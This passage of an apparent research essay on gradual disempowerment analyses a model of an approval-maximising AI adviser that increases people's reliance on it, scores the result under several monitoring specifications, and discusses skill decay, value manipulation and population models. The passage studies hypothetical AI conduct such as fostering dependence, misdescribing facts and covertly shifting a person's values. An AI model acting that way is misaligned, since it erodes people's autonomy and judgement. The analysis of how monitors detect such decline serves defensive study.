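The second result is about the length of the relationship. The paper's adviser tries to maximise approval, and its discount factor γ, or patience, reflects how much later steps matter to it. Raising the share costs it a little approval now and brings more later, so it stops when the remaining room for growth no longer repays the cost. With the paper's numbers (g = 0.01, δ = 0 and a starting share of 0), a patience of about 0.909 or less means that the share never rises. Above that, it rises until h is at most 10(1 − γ)/γ:

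| Patience γ | Steps for which the share rises | Final share | Final h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 64 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.999 | 459 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

All four relationships look the same on the first day. For any loss below the maximum, some level of patience leads to a larger loss. Oberman concludes that a bound that depends on the starting share but not on γ cannot limit the loss to less than its maximum. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't imply that most advisers cause large losses.

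A bound that accounts for γ puts the guaranteed value at most ε/(1 − γ)² below what the person could attain alone. The person can never lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.95 the bound is informative only while the share is below 0.05. In this example, the share passes 0.05 at step 6.

### One history, many scores

In the second row of the table, h(t) = 0.99^t up to step 64 and stays at 0.526 afterwards. We score this history alongside the one with a patience of 0.99, where the loss is much larger, to show which specifications register the difference. The discounted scores use λ = 0.95 in both columns.

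| Specification | Patience 0.95 | Patience 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of at most 0.01 per step | holds | holds |
| Loss of at most 0.05 per 20 steps (margin) | −0.132 | −0.132 |
| G(h ≥ 0.5) (margin) | 0.026 | −0.400 |
| Average of h over steps 0 to 100 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Discounted always, G_λ h | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Discounted sum | 0.843 | 0.840 |
| Discounted wait for recovery, G F_λ h | 0.526 | 0.100 |
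| Mean payoff | 0.526 | 0.100 |
| Total loss of at most 20 | fails at step 71 | fails at step 71 |

The two histories are identical up to step 64. Even for a single history, the score depends heavily on the specification. The scores in the first column that are on the same scale as h range from 0.526 to 0.934.

The margin above 0.5 depends only on the final level. It is so small that raising the patience from 0.95 to 0.952 would make it negative, because the share would then rise for another five steps. Nobody could estimate a real adviser's patience that precisely, so knowing that the formula is satisfied is of little use without also knowing the margin.

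The average is higher than the final level because it includes the early steps, when the person still made most of the choices. It falls to 0.54 when taken over the first 1,000 steps. The mean payoff removes this effect entirely. The recovery formula gives the same 0.526 because h never rises, so waiting never gives a higher value.

Under "discounted always", the worst step is step 18, where the share is 0.165 and the weight is 0.397, giving a weighted loss of 0.066. Later losses are larger, but their smaller weights more than offset this, so the score would be the same even if the share kept rising forever. The discounted sum includes the later steps, but about half of its weight falls on the first 14 steps, when h is still above 0.87. With λ = 0.999, the scores for the first history drop to 0.555 for "discounted always" and 0.539 for the sum.

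Whether 0.843 or 0.526 is the better summary depends on what γ represents. If γ is the probability that the relationship survives each step, only 4 per cent of relationships last until step 64, and 0.843 is the better summary. But γ could instead describe only how the adviser plans, while the person keeps using the adviser for decades. The person then spends nearly all of that time at 0.526, and the discounted sum is badly misleading. The second reading seems closer to the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people depend on AI systems permanently.

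The loss budget counts the shortfall from full influence, since h starts at 1. The total is 17.0 by step 64 and grows by 0.474 with each later step, so it passes 20 at step 71, the seventy-second round.

The limit on losses over 20 steps gives the earliest warning. With a stored value, a monitor can report a violation at step 6, when h is 0.941. Reliance in this model grows fastest at the start, when it has the most room to grow, so a rate test is unusually effective. But it can miss slower growth. With g = 0.001 and a patience of 0.999, h falls to 0.1 over 2,301 steps without losing more than 0.02 in any 20 steps. The loss budget detects that decline at step 207, when h is 0.81.

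### What the share leaves out

The model represents compliance with a single number, although people trust advice more on some subjects than on others. A share of 0.474 could mean that someone follows roughly half the advice on every subject, or nearly all of it on money and almost none on politics. Separate signals for each subject would distinguish these cases.

People also blend advice with their own judgement, which the model rules out. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured this in a forecasting experiment and estimated that people gave advice a weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI system and 0.55 when it came from a personal one. These weights are a poor substitute for the share of behaviour that a person can no longer control. Treating them as ε would make h only 0.35 or 0.45 from the start, but people also gave human experts a weight of 0.55, and moving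 halfway towards a well-informed adviser is often just good forecasting.

A more serious omission is the loss of skill. The index always compares the person with what they could do alone at the start, even if they have since forgotten how. Suppose disuse lowers their chance of completing the hard task from 1 to 0.7. With a share of 0.474, the guaranteed value is 0.526 × 0.7 ≈ 0.37, well below the floor of 0.5 that the earlier calculation just met. If the adviser disappeared, ε would drop to 0 and h = 1 − ε would return to 1, but the person would still complete the hard task only 70 per cent of the time.

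*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models skill and reliance together. Skill grows with practice and decays when people delegate, while delegation grows whenever the AI system performs better than they do. If the delegated fraction is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If the fraction adapts, there are two stable outcomes, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and complete delegation. Small initial differences can determine which one a person reaches.

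The loss in that model can occur even if the AI adviser has no goal of making people rely on it. Performance can improve at first and end up worse than it would have been without AI, so a requirement on the quality of the work would give false reassurance early on. With a more capable AI system, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome.

Oberman also leaves out changes in what the person wants. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might misdescribe the forest, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect the person's view. It might also pressure them, without their noticing, into caring less about the forest. They could then ignore all further advice and act entirely on their own judgement, so ε would be 0 and h would be 1. Detecting this change would require a separate signal for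 how far their values are still their own, which is much harder to measure than compliance.

Finally, the model covers one person and one adviser, while gradual disempowerment concerns whole societies. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population whose members copy whichever way of working seems more advantageous. Using AI erodes a person's skill, which makes working without AI less attractive, but AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce similar things. When the first effect is sufficiently stronger than the second, the population can settle at either low or high adoption.

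High adoption is harder to reverse than to reach. In a simplified version of the model, where fully skilled unaided work is worth 1, adoption jumps to a high level once the basic benefit of AI reaches about 0.925, and it doesn't fall back until that benefit drops to about 0.325. Populations with the same adoption and the same average skill can also differ, because everyone in one may have middling skill while the other is split between experts and people who depend on AI. An average of h over the population would be the same for both. A requirement such as AG EF(h ≥ 0.8), which means that recovery always remains possible, might also hold for each user considered alone but fail for the population, because one person can go back to practising while everyone else's choices stay fixed.
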